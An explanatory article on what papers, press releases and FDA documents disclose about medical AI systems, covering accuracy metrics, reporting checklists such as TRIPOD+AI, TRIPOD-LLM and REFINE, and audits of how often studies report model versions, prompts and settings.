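# Transparency in reporting medical AI: what papers, press releases and regulatory files disclose, and why it matters

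## What does a reader need to know about a medical AI system, and where is it written down?

Medical AI is software trained on health records, images or text to detect disease, predict what will happen to a patient or answer clinical questions. Most people hear of it through short reports of success, such as "An AI detected the disease with 94% accuracy" (an invented but typical example). That sentence can be true but of little use to a doctor or hospital buyer, because it omits the model type and version, the training and test data, the reference standard, the comparison group and the place of use.

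### What the sentence leaves out

Model type is the kind of algorithm inside the system. A regression is a formula that combines weighted measurements, such as age and blood pressure, into a risk. According to the glossary of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, a convolutional neural network slides small filters over an image to pick up edges and textures and builds these into larger patterns. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. These systems fail in different ways, so a reader needs to know the type to know which errors to look for. An LLM, for example, can invent a finding in fluent prose, which a regression cannot do.

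Regulators also care about the type of AI. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on devices that use generative AI (models that produce new text, images or other content, including LLMs) and warned that they may bring risks that other AI devices do not. MedTech Dive reported that, as of September 2026, no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. In *A short guide for medical professionals in the era of artificial intelligence*, Meskó and Görög (2020) advise scepticism about any announcement that mentions AI without describing the exact method.

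The model version is the exact release or dated snapshot that someone tested or sold. Some models are "locked", meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Others change, and a product can keep its name while the model inside it changes. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that US law lets a manufacturer make certain planned changes to a device already on sale without a new submission to FDA, under a predetermined change control plan. Without the version, a reader cannot tell whether the 94% belongs to the system now on offer or to an earlier version.

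A reader also needs to know about the training data, the records, images or text from which the model learned. Without this information, they cannot judge whether the data included patients like their own. *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* (Shick, Webber and colleagues, 2024), a commentary by FDA scientists, gives the example of a device that learned from older adults with diabetes and may work less well in children with the same condition. The size of a dataset can also mislead. Meskó and Görög point out that some research groups enlarge a dataset by rotating the images they already have. The number of images can therefore double without any patients being added.

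Test data are the cases on which developers measure the finished model's performance. Developers must keep these cases out of training. Otherwise the score may partly reflect memorization, and a reader who knows nothing about the test data cannot rule that out. The term "validation" can confuse readers because many AI developers use it for the stage at which they choose between candidate models, before any final test. FDA avoids using the word in that sense. External validation, by contrast, is a test of the finished model on patients from places or times not represented in the data used to build it.

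A reader also needs to know which cases were excluded from the test. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, describes two hypothetical phone apps for skin disease that use the same diagnostic model. App A rejects more photographs as poor quality than app B does. App A may well score better, because some of the photographs it rejects are good pictures of difficult cases. FDA suggests reporting the share of rejected images and recalculating the results as if the model had got all of those images wrong. Suppose the invented 94% came from 900 photographs, after the software had rejected another 100. Counting those 100 as wrong lowers the figure to 84.6%.

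The reference standard is the diagnosis or outcome that researchers treat as correct when they score the model. It might come from a biopsy, a panel of specialists or a billing code in a hospital record. If it is one radiologist's opinion, then "94% accuracy" means that the model agreed with that radiologist in 94% of cases, whether or not the radiologist was right. A reader needs to know the standard to interpret the accuracy figure. Researchers used to call it a "gold standard", and Trevethan's *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* attributes the change of term to doubts about whether such standards deserved the name.

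Without a comparison group, readers cannot tell whether a figure of 94% improves on current care. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (2026) names the usual designs: a model against clinicians, one model against another, and clinicians reading with the software against clinicians reading without it. A good result in one design does not establish a good result in the others, since a model that outperforms doctors on its own may not help them when they use it. In its draft guidance, the FDA asks for the comparison to be made on the same patients, because one group may be harder to diagnose than another.

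Place of use covers the clinic, the equipment, the staff and the point in a patient's care at which the output arrives. Without this information, a reader cannot judge whether a system will work as well in ordinary conditions as it did in testing. Meskó and Görög describe a Google system used in Thailand to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. It was more than 90% accurate and gave results in under ten minutes, while the existing process could take up to ten weeks. In the clinics, however, it had problems that the accuracy figure did not reflect. Weak internet connections sometimes stopped it altogether. It gave no result for scans below a quality threshold, and nurses had to spend time editing images it would not analyse.

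### What the accuracy figures measure

The number itself needs unpacking. Suppose that researchers ran the imaginary system on 1,000 people, 50 of whom had the disease according to the reference standard. These invented counts would justify the announcement:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports disease | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Model reports no disease | 10 | 900 | 910 |
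| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that were right, which here is 40 plus 900 out of 1,000, or 94%. A program that labeled everyone healthy would score 95% on the same people and find no disease. Medical researchers therefore prefer other measures, and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives their standard definitions.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 900 of 950, or about 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, here 40 of 90, or about 44%. A patient who tests positive wants to know that last figure, and in this example the result is more likely wrong than right.

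There is a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as disease. A lower threshold catches more ill people but raises more false alarms. Developers therefore often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen ill person higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't show which threshold a hospital will use or how many false alarms will follow.

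Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. Grunau and Linn (2018), in a commentary on Trevethan's article, note that the proportion of ill people in a study is often artificial because the researcher decides how many ill and healthy people to include.

The 80% sensitivity is also uncertain because it is based on only 50 ill people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 67% to 89%. FDA recommends in its draft that manufacturers give such an interval with every performance estimate.

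The most useful thing a study can give a reader is the table of counts, because every measure above except AUROC can be calculated from it. The table can also be rebuilt from the sensitivity, the specificity and the numbers of ill and healthy people, as *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* (2025) did for studies that had not printed one. Many studies reported too little even for this, and the table cannot be rebuilt from "94% accuracy" alone.

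### Where the facts may appear

Eight kinds of document can carry these facts, and they differ a good deal in who stands behind them.

| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it | Who mainly reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol (the plan of a study) | The research team, before the study starts | An ethics committee, often a funder | Reviewers and other researchers |
| Paper | The researchers | Journal editors and peer reviewers | Researchers and specialist clinicians |
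| Abstract (the paper's short summary) | The same researchers | The same editors and reviewers | Anyone searching the literature |
| Press release | A press office at a university, journal or company | Usually the researchers or managers concerned | Journalists and investors |
| News story | A journalist | An editor | The public |
| Device summary (posted by FDA) | Usually the manufacturer, sometimes FDA staff | FDA | Other manufacturers, researchers, hospital buyers |
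| Product label, including instructions for use | The manufacturer | FDA, when it reviews the device | Clinicians and other users |
| Model card (a short structured description) | The developer | Often nobody outside the company | Buyers and technical staff |

A protocol lets a reader compare what researchers planned with what they did. For example, *Artificial intelligence for detecting autism spectrum disorder*, a review from October 2026, reports that the reviewers registered one tool for judging the quality of studies but switched to another during the work, and explains why. Because the registration is public, readers could have found the switch even if the reviewers hadn't disclosed it.

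A full paper has room for all seven facts, and reporting guidelines are meant to ensure they are included. An abstract has only a few hundred words. Press releases and news stories are further removed from the data, and the wording can change along the way even when nobody has a commercial motive. Shick and colleagues described how FDA's device centre brought a "working description" of transparency to a public workshop in October 2021, where participants "generally aligned" with it. *FDA defines 'transparency' for AI medical devices*, a story on the trade news site AuntMinnie, quoted the description accurately but called it a "new definition" that the scientists had based on workshop discussions. This made the agency's proposal look like a result of the workshop.

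Regulatory documents are another source of this information. The FDA posts a public summary for most devices it authorises, but not for software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. Its 2025 draft guidance recommends that an AI device's label state that the device uses AI, describe the model's architecture at a high level, and give the source, size and demographic make-up of the data used to develop the model. It also recommends that the label describe the test data and how experts determined the reference standard. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* describes European Union rules that require manufacturers to give users information about a device's safety and quality, including instructions for use.

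The same FDA draft has a sample model card, which opens with the device's name, version, date and model architecture. A completed card would provide most of the information missing from the invented announcement. However, manufacturers don't have to produce one. FDA describes the card as only an example, and "should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation. Manufacturers may also keep trade secrets out of the public summary. The guidance was still a draft in April 2026, when the head of FDA's device centre said a final version was planned, MedTech Dive reported.

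A reader may have to look in a paper for the training data, in the device summary for the authorised use and on the label for the current version. Combining these sources works only if all three describe the same model, which is hard to confirm when the paper does not name a version.

### Disclosure about a system and explanation of an output

In medical AI, "transparency" can mean either disclosure or explanation, and the two are easily confused. Disclosure covers the system as a whole, including what it is, what it was trained on and how well it performed in tests. Explanation covers a single output, such as why the software flagged a particular patient's scan. A common form is a heat map that highlights the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the result.

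Information about how a system was built and tested can exist without explanations of its individual results, and vice versa. A company could publish its training data, its test results and every weight of a deep neural network, and a doctor might still not know why the network called a particular scan abnormal. FDA says in its draft that a user can follow a simple decision tree but may not be able to fully understand a deep network's recommendation, even with full information about its inputs, nodes and weights. Conversely, a heat map over one lung doesn't show that the model was trained only on patients from a single hospital.

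How much explanation clinicians need is disputed. *Trustworthy and ethical AI-enabled cardiovascular care*, a rapid review, records the view that they may not need detailed explanations of predictions that researchers have validated, provided they know the main factors behind them. That seems reasonable, and it makes disclosure more important, because a doctor who cannot inspect the system's reasoning has to rely on its test results.

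Official definitions of transparency cover both meanings. Shick and colleagues define it as "the degree to which appropriate information about a device" reaches stakeholders clearly. That information includes intended use, development, performance and, "when available, logic". Development and performance cover the data used to build and test the device. FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts adopted nearly the same wording in *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024). There, "logic" means information about how a device reached a result, and "explainability" is the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of that logic. Reporting guidelines and device summaries deal mainly with disclosure.

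The word "appropriate" in the definition leaves open which facts a manufacturer has to publish, so patients, healthcare providers and manufacturers could all accept the definition while wanting different things. At the 2021 workshop, patients asked for labels that include the demographics of the training data, and healthcare providers wanted a detailed public summary of each authorisation decision. Manufacturers wanted transparency "aligned with proprietary needs" and thought their existing manuals and user training already gave users enough information.

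## What do the reporting guidelines ask authors to disclose?

Medical journals use reporting guidelines to keep papers from omitting basic facts. Each guideline is an agreed list of items that a paper on a given type of study should disclose. Authors fill in the list with the page where they report each item. Many journals require the completed list at submission, according to the *TRIPOD + AI statement* entry in the EQUATOR Network's online library of guidelines. Lists for randomised trials, diagnostic tests and prediction models existed before 2020. Since then, research groups have extended them to AI and written new ones for LLMs.

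### How experts agree on a list

The development of TRIPOD+AI, the main checklist for clinical prediction models, followed the usual procedure. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) report that they registered the project with the EQUATOR Network in May 2019 as a guideline under development and drew up 65 candidate items from the 2015 version of TRIPOD, other checklists and reviews of published papers.

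The next step was a Delphi survey, in which experts rate items anonymously, see how the whole group rated them and then rate again. In spring 2021, 170 of the 292 people invited took part in the first round. The organisers kept the items that at least 70% of them rated desirable or essential, and dropped, merged or reworded the others. In the second round, 200 people rated 59 items. An item on involving patients and the public got 69%, just short of the threshold, but the steering group kept it for discussion and it is now item 19. In July 2022, 28 people met online to debate the 17 items that most needed discussion, and had one minute to vote on each. The final list has 27 items, divided into 52 subitems.

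This procedure gives a list some authority because statisticians, clinicians, journal editors, regulators and patients all contributed to it. But it measures what experts consider important and doesn't test whether papers improve when authors use the list. The panel was also geographically narrow. Of the 200 experts in the second round, 123 were in Europe, ten in Asia and one in Africa.

The process is also slow, with nearly five years between registration and publication. ChatGPT appeared after the final vote, and Collins and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider LLMs. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) did so in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, which they developed in eight months using a shortened Delphi survey. They concede that the speed may have limited the breadth of opinion behind the list, and they plan for an expert panel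 to review it every three months.

A newer list covers LLMs and other foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, began with 39 items and finished with 44. Every item that came to a vote reached the 75% needed to keep it. This may be because the first draft was good, or because experts tend to keep items when they judge them one at a time and don't vote on the total length.

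### Which list fits which study

The right list depends mainly on how far a system has got, from first development to a full trial.

| Guideline | Year | What the study does | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Develops or evaluates a model that predicts a diagnosis or an outcome | 27 items, 52 subitems |
| STARD-AI | 2025 | Measures the diagnostic accuracy of an AI test | Extends the STARD 2015 list |
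| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | Tries a decision-support system in live care on a small scale | 17 AI items and 10 general ones |
| SPIRIT-AI | 2020 | Plans a clinical trial of an AI system | Extends the SPIRIT 2013 list |
| CONSORT-AI | 2020 | Reports the results of a randomised trial | Extends the CONSORT 2010 list |
| CLAIM | 2020, updated 2024 | Applies AI to medical images | 44 items |
| TRIPOD-LLM | 2025 | Develops, tunes, prompts or evaluates an LLM | 19 items, 50 subitems |
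| MI-CLEAR-LLM | 2024, updated 2025 | Measures the accuracy of an LLM | 8 categories |
| CHART | 2025 | Evaluates health advice from a chatbot | Separate checklist |
| REFINE | 2026 | Uses an LLM or other foundation model | 44 items in 6 sections |

If developers built a model to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, they would follow TRIPOD+AI in the paper introducing it and DECIDE-AI when reporting its first use on a ward. For a randomised trial, they would use SPIRIT-AI for the protocol and CONSORT-AI for the results.

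An extension adds items to an existing reporting guideline and keeps the original ones. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, built CONSORT-AI on a 2010 list that already set the minimum for reporting any randomised trial. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the plan for STARD-AI, argued that another extension was needed because much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had been published without an AI-specific guideline. This made it hard for readers to judge individual studies or compare them.

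### Where the items agree and differ

Three of the lists show how much the items have in common. The numbers are those of the items themselves.

| Fact | TRIPOD+AI | TRIPOD-LLM | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model type | 12c: type, reason for choosing it, all building steps | 6b: architecture, training and tuning | 1.2: architecture, and size if available |
| Version | No separate item | 6a: name, version, last date of training | 1.1: name, version, release date, end of training data |
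| Training data | 5a, 5b: sources, dates, how representative | 5a to 5c: sources, contents, dates of oldest and newest text | 1.3: summary of the training text and any clinical data |
| Input handling | 7, 27a: preparation, and what to do with poor or missing inputs | 5d, 19e: the same | 4.8, 4.9: preparation and missing data |
| Human interaction | 27b: what users must do, and the skill they need | 19d, 19f: the same, plus human oversight | 3.2, 6.2: who ran the prompts, and the place in clinical work |
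| Error analysis | No separate item | 7a: presence and type of errors, for tasks such as summarising | 5.5: failure analysis |
| Code and model | 18f, 22: analysis code, and the model itself | 14f: code to reproduce the results | 1.7: code, data and model files |

All three lists cover the data, its preparation, the code and the people who use the system. Under item 18f of TRIPOD+AI, however, authors only have to say whether their analysis code is available, so "the code is not available" is a complete answer. Under item 22, they describe the model itself in enough detail for someone else to make predictions for new patients, but they may still report that it is proprietary.

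The clearest difference between the guidelines is whether they include an item for the model's version. A guideline for people who build a model has less need of one, because their paper describes the model from scratch. The omission matters when a hospital tests a product it bought. TRIPOD+AI marks each item as relevant to development, evaluation or both, and items 12c and 22 apply only to development. A hospital could therefore complete every item for an evaluation study without naming the model's type or version. Item 12g, on how the authors calculated the predictions, might lead the hospital to name the type, but no item would lead it to name the version.

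The lists also treat errors differently. TRIPOD+AI covers overall performance, with confidence intervals and results for key groups of patients, but has no item for examining individual mistakes. Among the trial guidelines, CONSORT-AI requires an analysis of performance errors, and SPIRIT-AI recommends that researchers plan in advance how to identify them, according to *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026), a review in the Journal of Medical Internet Research (JMIR). Both also cover who will use the system, what expertise they need, how they handle input data and how the output feeds into a decision. The extra detail makes sense for a trial, where a wrong answer can change a patient's treatment. Examining errors can also show patterns that an average hides, such as whether ten missed cancers were scattered at random or all came from the same scanner.

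### What language models added

An LLM, unlike a locked model, can give different answers to the same input, and a commercial LLM may also change without notice. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025), the update of MI-CLEAR-LLM, explains what authors need to disclose as a result.

Park and colleagues ask researchers to report a model's minor version where possible and, for proprietary models, the date they ran their queries, because a model's name can cover several versions. "GPT-4o" on a chat website, for example, could mean any of three snapshots, dated May, August and November 2024, and users might not know which. The query date is a poor substitute for the snapshot because it only narrows down which version was probably running.

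Results can also depend on how researchers access the model. A chat website may add hidden instructions or carry over information from earlier sessions, and within a session each answer depends on the earlier questions. Through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, researchers can submit each question separately. Typing 100 exam questions into one long chat is therefore a different experiment from sending 100 separate requests, even with the same model.

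The wording of a prompt can change a model's output. Park and colleagues cite a radiology study in which the instruction to "calculate" a LI-RADS category, a grade for liver lesions, produced substantially different outputs from the instruction to "determine" it. They want authors to print representative prompts in full so that readers can copy and paste them. TRIPOD-LLM's items cover how authors designed and chose their prompts and what data they used to do so, but none explicitly requires the exact wording. Item 2.3 of REFINE does require it.

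Sampling settings control how much chance affects an LLM's answer. An LLM writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word and then picking one, which isn't always the most likely. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. When temperature is close to zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely word, and its answers vary less than at higher temperatures.

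Because answers vary, researchers often ask the same question several times, and the rule for combining the answers can change the score a great deal. Suppose that a model gets a diagnostic question right 70% of the time, that each attempt is independent, and that researchers ask three times:

- Scored on the first answer, the model gets 70%.
- Scored by majority vote, it gets 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%.
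- If any correct answer counts, it gets 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%.

Real attempts are not independent, since a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again, so the gap between 70% and 97% would be smaller in practice. But a reader who sees only "97% accuracy" can't tell which scoring rule produced it. Park and colleagues quote a published example by Suh and others, in which models offered three diagnoses per case in each of five attempts. A case counted as a success if any of the up to 15 guesses was right. Suh and others disclosed this rule, so readers can discount the score.

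The last addition concerns test questions that may already be in the model's training data. LLMs learn from huge collections of online text, which may include the journal quizzes and exam questions that researchers later use as tests. Under item 5c of TRIPOD-LLM, authors give the dates of the oldest and newest text used in development and in the test, and under item 4.4 of REFINE they say when the test set became public. If the test set became public after the training data ended, the model can hardly have learned from it; otherwise, the dates show only that it could have. Park and colleagues also describe an indirect route, in which a researcher who has seen the test cases may unintentionally write prompts that suit them. They recommend reporting whether the prompt writers had seen the test data.

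### A vague methods paragraph, rewritten

Here is an invented paragraph of a common kind:

> We used a state-of-the-art AI model to detect pneumonia in chest X-ray data from our hospital. We optimised the prompt and compared the model's answers with expert opinion. The model performed well, with an accuracy of 94%.

The left-hand column below, read from top to bottom, is a version that follows the LLM guidelines. All the details are invented.

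| Rewritten paragraph | Items behind the addition |
|---|---|
| We tested Sampler 3 (Example Labs, proprietary), snapshot of 14 March 2026, whose training data end in June 2025. | TRIPOD-LLM 6a; MI-CLEAR-LLM, model identification |
| The developer does not disclose the sources of those data. We did no further training. | TRIPOD-LLM 5a; MI-CLEAR-LLM, adaptation strategy |
| We ran all queries from 4 to 8 May 2026 through the developer's API, each as a separate request. | TRIPOD-LLM 7c; MI-CLEAR-LLM, access mode and prompt execution |
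| The model read radiologists' written reports, not the X-rays. We used 1,000 consecutive reports on adults, in English, from one hospital, dated January to March 2026. | TRIPOD-LLM 5a to 5c; MI-CLEAR-LLM, input data type |
| We removed patients' names and left out 22 further reports that had no findings section. | TRIPOD-LLM 5d, 5e |
| One author tried six prompts on 60 other reports from December 2025. She had not seen the test reports, which have never been public. | TRIPOD-LLM 9a, 9b; MI-CLEAR-LLM, independence of test data |
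| The final prompt was: "Does this report describe current pneumonia? Answer yes or no." | MI-CLEAR-LLM, prompt optimisation; REFINE 2.3 |
| We set the temperature to 0, asked three times and took the majority answer. All three answers agreed for 981 reports. | TRIPOD-LLM 6c; MI-CLEAR-LLM, stochasticity management |
| Two radiologists, with 8 and 12 years' experience, labelled every report from written instructions, without seeing the model's answers. They agreed on 968, and a third radiologist decided the rest. | TRIPOD-LLM 7d, 8a to 8c; REFINE 4.7 |
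| The model found 40 of the 50 reports that described pneumonia and wrongly flagged 50 of the other 950. | TRIPOD-LLM 16d, 17 |
| We read all 60 errors. In 31 of the false alarms, the report described pneumonia that had cleared. | REFINE 5.5 |
| Our code is public. The reports are not, to protect patients' privacy. | TRIPOD-LLM 14e, 14f; REFINE 1.7 |

The accuracy is still 94%, but readers now know that the model was reading text in which a radiologist had already described the X-ray, which is much easier than reading the image. They also know that it missed one pneumonia report in five. A hospital that wanted to use the model would also know to watch for reports of old infections.

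One row remains almost empty because the authors don't know what data Sampler 3 was trained on. TRIPOD-LLM allows them to report the data source as "unknown". Authors who use an existing model can cite whatever its developer has published or state that the information is not available. This is reasonable, since researchers can't disclose what a company withholds, but readers may learn nothing about the training data from a paper that satisfies the item. Only the developer can provide that information, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

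The new version is several times as long as the old one, and a full paper would need still more, including ethics approval (item 13), funding (14a) and the intended users (3b). Lack of space is not much of an excuse for leaving things out, because Collins and colleagues allow authors to put details in a supplement or refer to a public protocol.

### A complete report can describe a bad study

Suppose the pneumonia researchers had adjusted the prompt on the same 1,000 reports they used for the test, and a single radiologist had set the reference standard after looking at the model's answers. If they stated all this plainly, they could still tick the same checklist boxes. Under item 8c of TRIPOD+AI, authors likewise report any steps they took to keep the people who judged the outcome from being influenced, and "we took none" is a full answer.

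Collins and colleagues say that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for appraising quality, and Gallifant and colleagues say the same of TRIPOD-LLM. The EQUATOR Network explains that reporting guidelines do not prescribe how to design or conduct research.

Authors fill in a reporting checklist before publication to show where each fact appears, and reviewers later use a separate instrument, a risk-of-bias tool, to decide whether those facts make the result believable. For prediction models that tool is PROBAST, and its version for AI is PROBAST+AI. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* planned the two kinds of instrument as separate from the start. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*, a proposal for testing a new cancer screen, recommends using both kinds of instrument and lists the four areas that PROBAST+AI covers: participants,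 predictors (the measurements that go into the model), outcomes and analysis. Reviewers also use PROBAST+AI to assess whether the study applies to the patients and setting they have in mind.

For the careless pneumonia study, a reviewer would object to the outcomes, because the radiologist had seen the model's answers, and to the analysis, because the authors had tuned the prompt on the test reports. The reviewer couldn't raise either objection to the vague paragraph, because it doesn't say who the experts were or which reports the authors used to optimise the prompt. Readers need good reporting to tell whether a study is sound, but good reporting doesn't make it sound. A completed checklist is therefore evidence that a study can be judged, and a journal or buyer would be mistaken to treat it as a certificate of quality.

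### Whether so many lists help authors

A researcher who has tested an LLM on chest X-rays could reasonably follow CLAIM, STARD-AI, TRIPOD-LLM, MI-CLEAR-LLM or REFINE. Two of these have 44 items and one has 50 subitems. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, a JMIR review, searched the literature up to February 2026, found 46 frameworks and called the landscape fragmented. The frameworks included separate lists for dermatology, dentistry, urology and heart imaging.

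The review's count of 46 frameworks includes general ethics papers and even a simulation study of sample sizes, but it has no separate entry for TRIPOD-LLM, CHART or MI-CLEAR-LLM, all of which were out by then. Some of its scoring is also hard to follow. It records TRIPOD+AI as covering neither technical nor clinical performance, although items 12e and 23a deal with how authors measure and report performance. It also marks frameworks down for not requiring validation on outside data, which reporting guidelines by their nature don't require. The headline result, that 63% of frameworks had gaps in all three areas examined, reflects these choices at least as much as the quality of the frameworks.

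The review describes two earlier projects that give better evidence of overlap. Lu and colleagues (2022) merged 15 reporting guidelines for clinical models into a list of 220 distinct items. Klement and El Emam (2023) took 17 guidelines that they rated highly, found that none covered everything, and combined them into a single new checklist, which JMIR's publisher adopted.

The guidelines use different terms for testing a finished model. Collins and colleagues call it "evaluation" and avoid the word "validation", Mese and colleagues call it "testing", and TRIPOD-LLM still uses "validation". The guideline writers also disagree about what one another's lists are for. Mese and colleagues describe TRIPOD-LLM as a list for diagnostic and prognostic prediction models, but Gallifant and colleagues wrote it to cover many other uses too, including summaries, translation and chatbots.

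Having several lists is reasonable, because a trial raises questions that a laboratory test doesn't, and the makers of the newer lists mostly intend them as supplements. Mese and colleagues suggest that a randomised trial of an LLM should use CONSORT-AI for the trial and REFINE for the model. TRIPOD-LLM is also less of a burden than its length suggests, since only 32 of its 50 subitems apply to every study, and its website shows authors just the ones that fit theirs. For most authors, one list for the study design and one for the LLM, if the study involves one, should be enough. With a third, they would probably have to report the same facts again under different item numbers and perhaps different names.

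Nobody has shown that each new list makes papers better. The JMIR review found that only two of the 46 frameworks had been empirically validated. One is a scoring tool for judging studies and the other measures whether clinicians accept a decision-support system, so neither is a reporting guideline.

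## How much do published studies leave out?

Researchers measure omissions by auditing published papers. They collect the studies on a topic, read each one against a checklist and count how many report each item. Recent audits cover LLM studies, randomised trials and prediction models. Five of these audits counted how many papers gave the model's version, and in four of them fewer than 30% did.

### Studies that test language models

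The largest audit of LLM studies covers radiology. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies in the field* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) checked 246 papers published between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2024 for items from MI-CLEAR-LLM and TRIPOD-LLM. All 246 papers named the model, but only 68 (27.6%) gave the exact version and 88 (35.8%) gave the date of use. Full prompts were included in 101 papers (41.1%) or their supplements. Another 81 papers gave only examples, and 64 gave no prompts.

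Most papers also gave little information about the role of chance. Only 56 (22.8%) reported how many times the researchers had asked each question. Suh and colleagues give two figures for how many papers mentioned sampling settings such as temperature. The figure is 41 (16.7%) in their abstract and main results table, but 34 (13.8%) in their running text. Their discussion uses the lower figure for temperature alone, which may explain the difference, but they do not say so. On either count, at least five in six papers gave no settings.

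Fewer than half of the papers (41.5%) reported whether the study was retrospective (using existing records) or prospective (collecting new data). Of the 47 papers that compared a model with human readers, 20 reported whether the readers were blinded.

An earlier audit found even less disclosure. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) examined 137 studies of chatbots that give health advice, identified through a literature search in October 2023. Only one fully described the version it tested. None comprehensively described the model and its settings, and 36 described no characteristics of the model. All but one used proprietary models, so readers could not fill the gaps by inspecting the models themselves.

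Studies in cancer care were better at reporting prompts. In *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 studies that compared LLMs with tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists agree on a patient's treatment. They judged that 23 studies gave the exact prompts or enough detail to repeat them. But only three fully reported the model's settings, and only nine tested whether the model gave the same answer when asked again. Four separated serious disagreements from minor ones. In some of the others, a small difference in a drug's dose could count the same as a completely wrong treatment.

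The most recent of these audits covers rehabilitation, including physiotherapy and occupational therapy. Cha (2026), in *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation*, found 43 publications up to July 2026, 38 of them from 2025 or 2026. An "exact model or version" was identifiable in 33, by far the best result for this item in any of the audits. But only 12 gave a full prompt or template, eight an access date and five the settings.

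*Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (Jeong, Cha and Suh, 2026) found no complete prompts in any of eight studies of chatbots for people affected by cancer. Eight studies are too few for a meaningful percentage, but the omission matters because patients use these chatbots directly. Three of the eight studies also reported neither safety risks nor steps to reduce them.

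### Randomised trials and prediction models

Randomised trials are the studies most likely to change medical practice, and journals have had rules for reporting them since the 1990s. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) scored 74 reports of 73 trials on the 14 items that CONSORT-AI adds to the general reporting checklist for trials. The reports were published up to April 2026, and the trials involved 24,150 people. All but one of the reports concerned an LLM.

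Nearly all the reports stated what the AI was for (98.6%) and what kind of output it gave (94.6%). Only 17 (23.0%) met the checklist item on the AI's version, and 27 (36.5%) met the one on performance errors. None fully described how the researchers handled poor-quality input. Ko and colleagues also looked for the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. Twenty reports (27.0%) included it, although CONSORT-AI does not require it. A typical report therefore lacks the details a hospital would need to set up the same chatbot.

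Trials often failed to report which version of an AI system they tested, even before many trials involved LLMs. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) audited 65 trials from the two years after CONSORT-AI appeared in September 2020. Many tested software that highlights suspicious tissue during a colonoscopy or improves medical images. The median trial satisfied 90% of the CONSORT-AI items, including those for trials in general. However, only 20% of the trials satisfied the item on the version, and 42% satisfied the item on access to the system or its code.

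Trial protocols have similar gaps. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (2025) covers 19 published trials and 21 protocols, and both lacked information on input data, error analysis and access to the code. This suggests that researchers already leave out some of the information when they plan a trial.

For prediction models, the pattern is different because researchers usually build the model themselves. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored 30 studies that predicted how patients with oesophageal cancer would respond to treatment, using a modified TRIPOD+AI list of 56 items. The median study met 64.79% of the items that applied to it. All but one study named the source of its data, but only a third described the finished model in enough detail,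 and just under half explained how the model calculated a prediction. None justified its sample size or gave access to a protocol.

Imaging papers also tend to be weakest in reporting their methods. *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* (2025) scored 325 studies of tumour imaging against the CLAIM reporting checklist. On average, they earned 98% of the points for the title and abstract, but only 52% (19.8 of 38) for methods.

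### The gaps item by item

The table lists the audits' results for five facts. The last column shows what a paper had to contain to count as reporting a fact, which varied a good deal.

| Fact | Audit | Papers that gave it | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Huo and colleagues | 1 of 137 (1%) | A full description of the version |
| Version | Suh and colleagues | 68 of 246 (28%) | The exact version |
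| Version | Cha | 33 of 43 (77%) | An "exact model or version" |
| Version | Ko and colleagues | 17 of 74 (23%) | The version, plus any changes to it and other details |
| Version | Martindale and colleagues | 20% of 65 | The version, or the item did not apply |
| Training data | Yan and colleagues | 29 of 30 (97%) | The source of the data |
| Prompts | Suh and colleagues | 101 of 246 (41%) | Full prompts, in the paper or a supplement |
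| Prompts | Cha | 12 of 43 (28%) | A full prompt or template |
| Prompts | Konzmann and colleagues | 23 of 31 (74%) | Exact prompts, or enough detail to repeat them |
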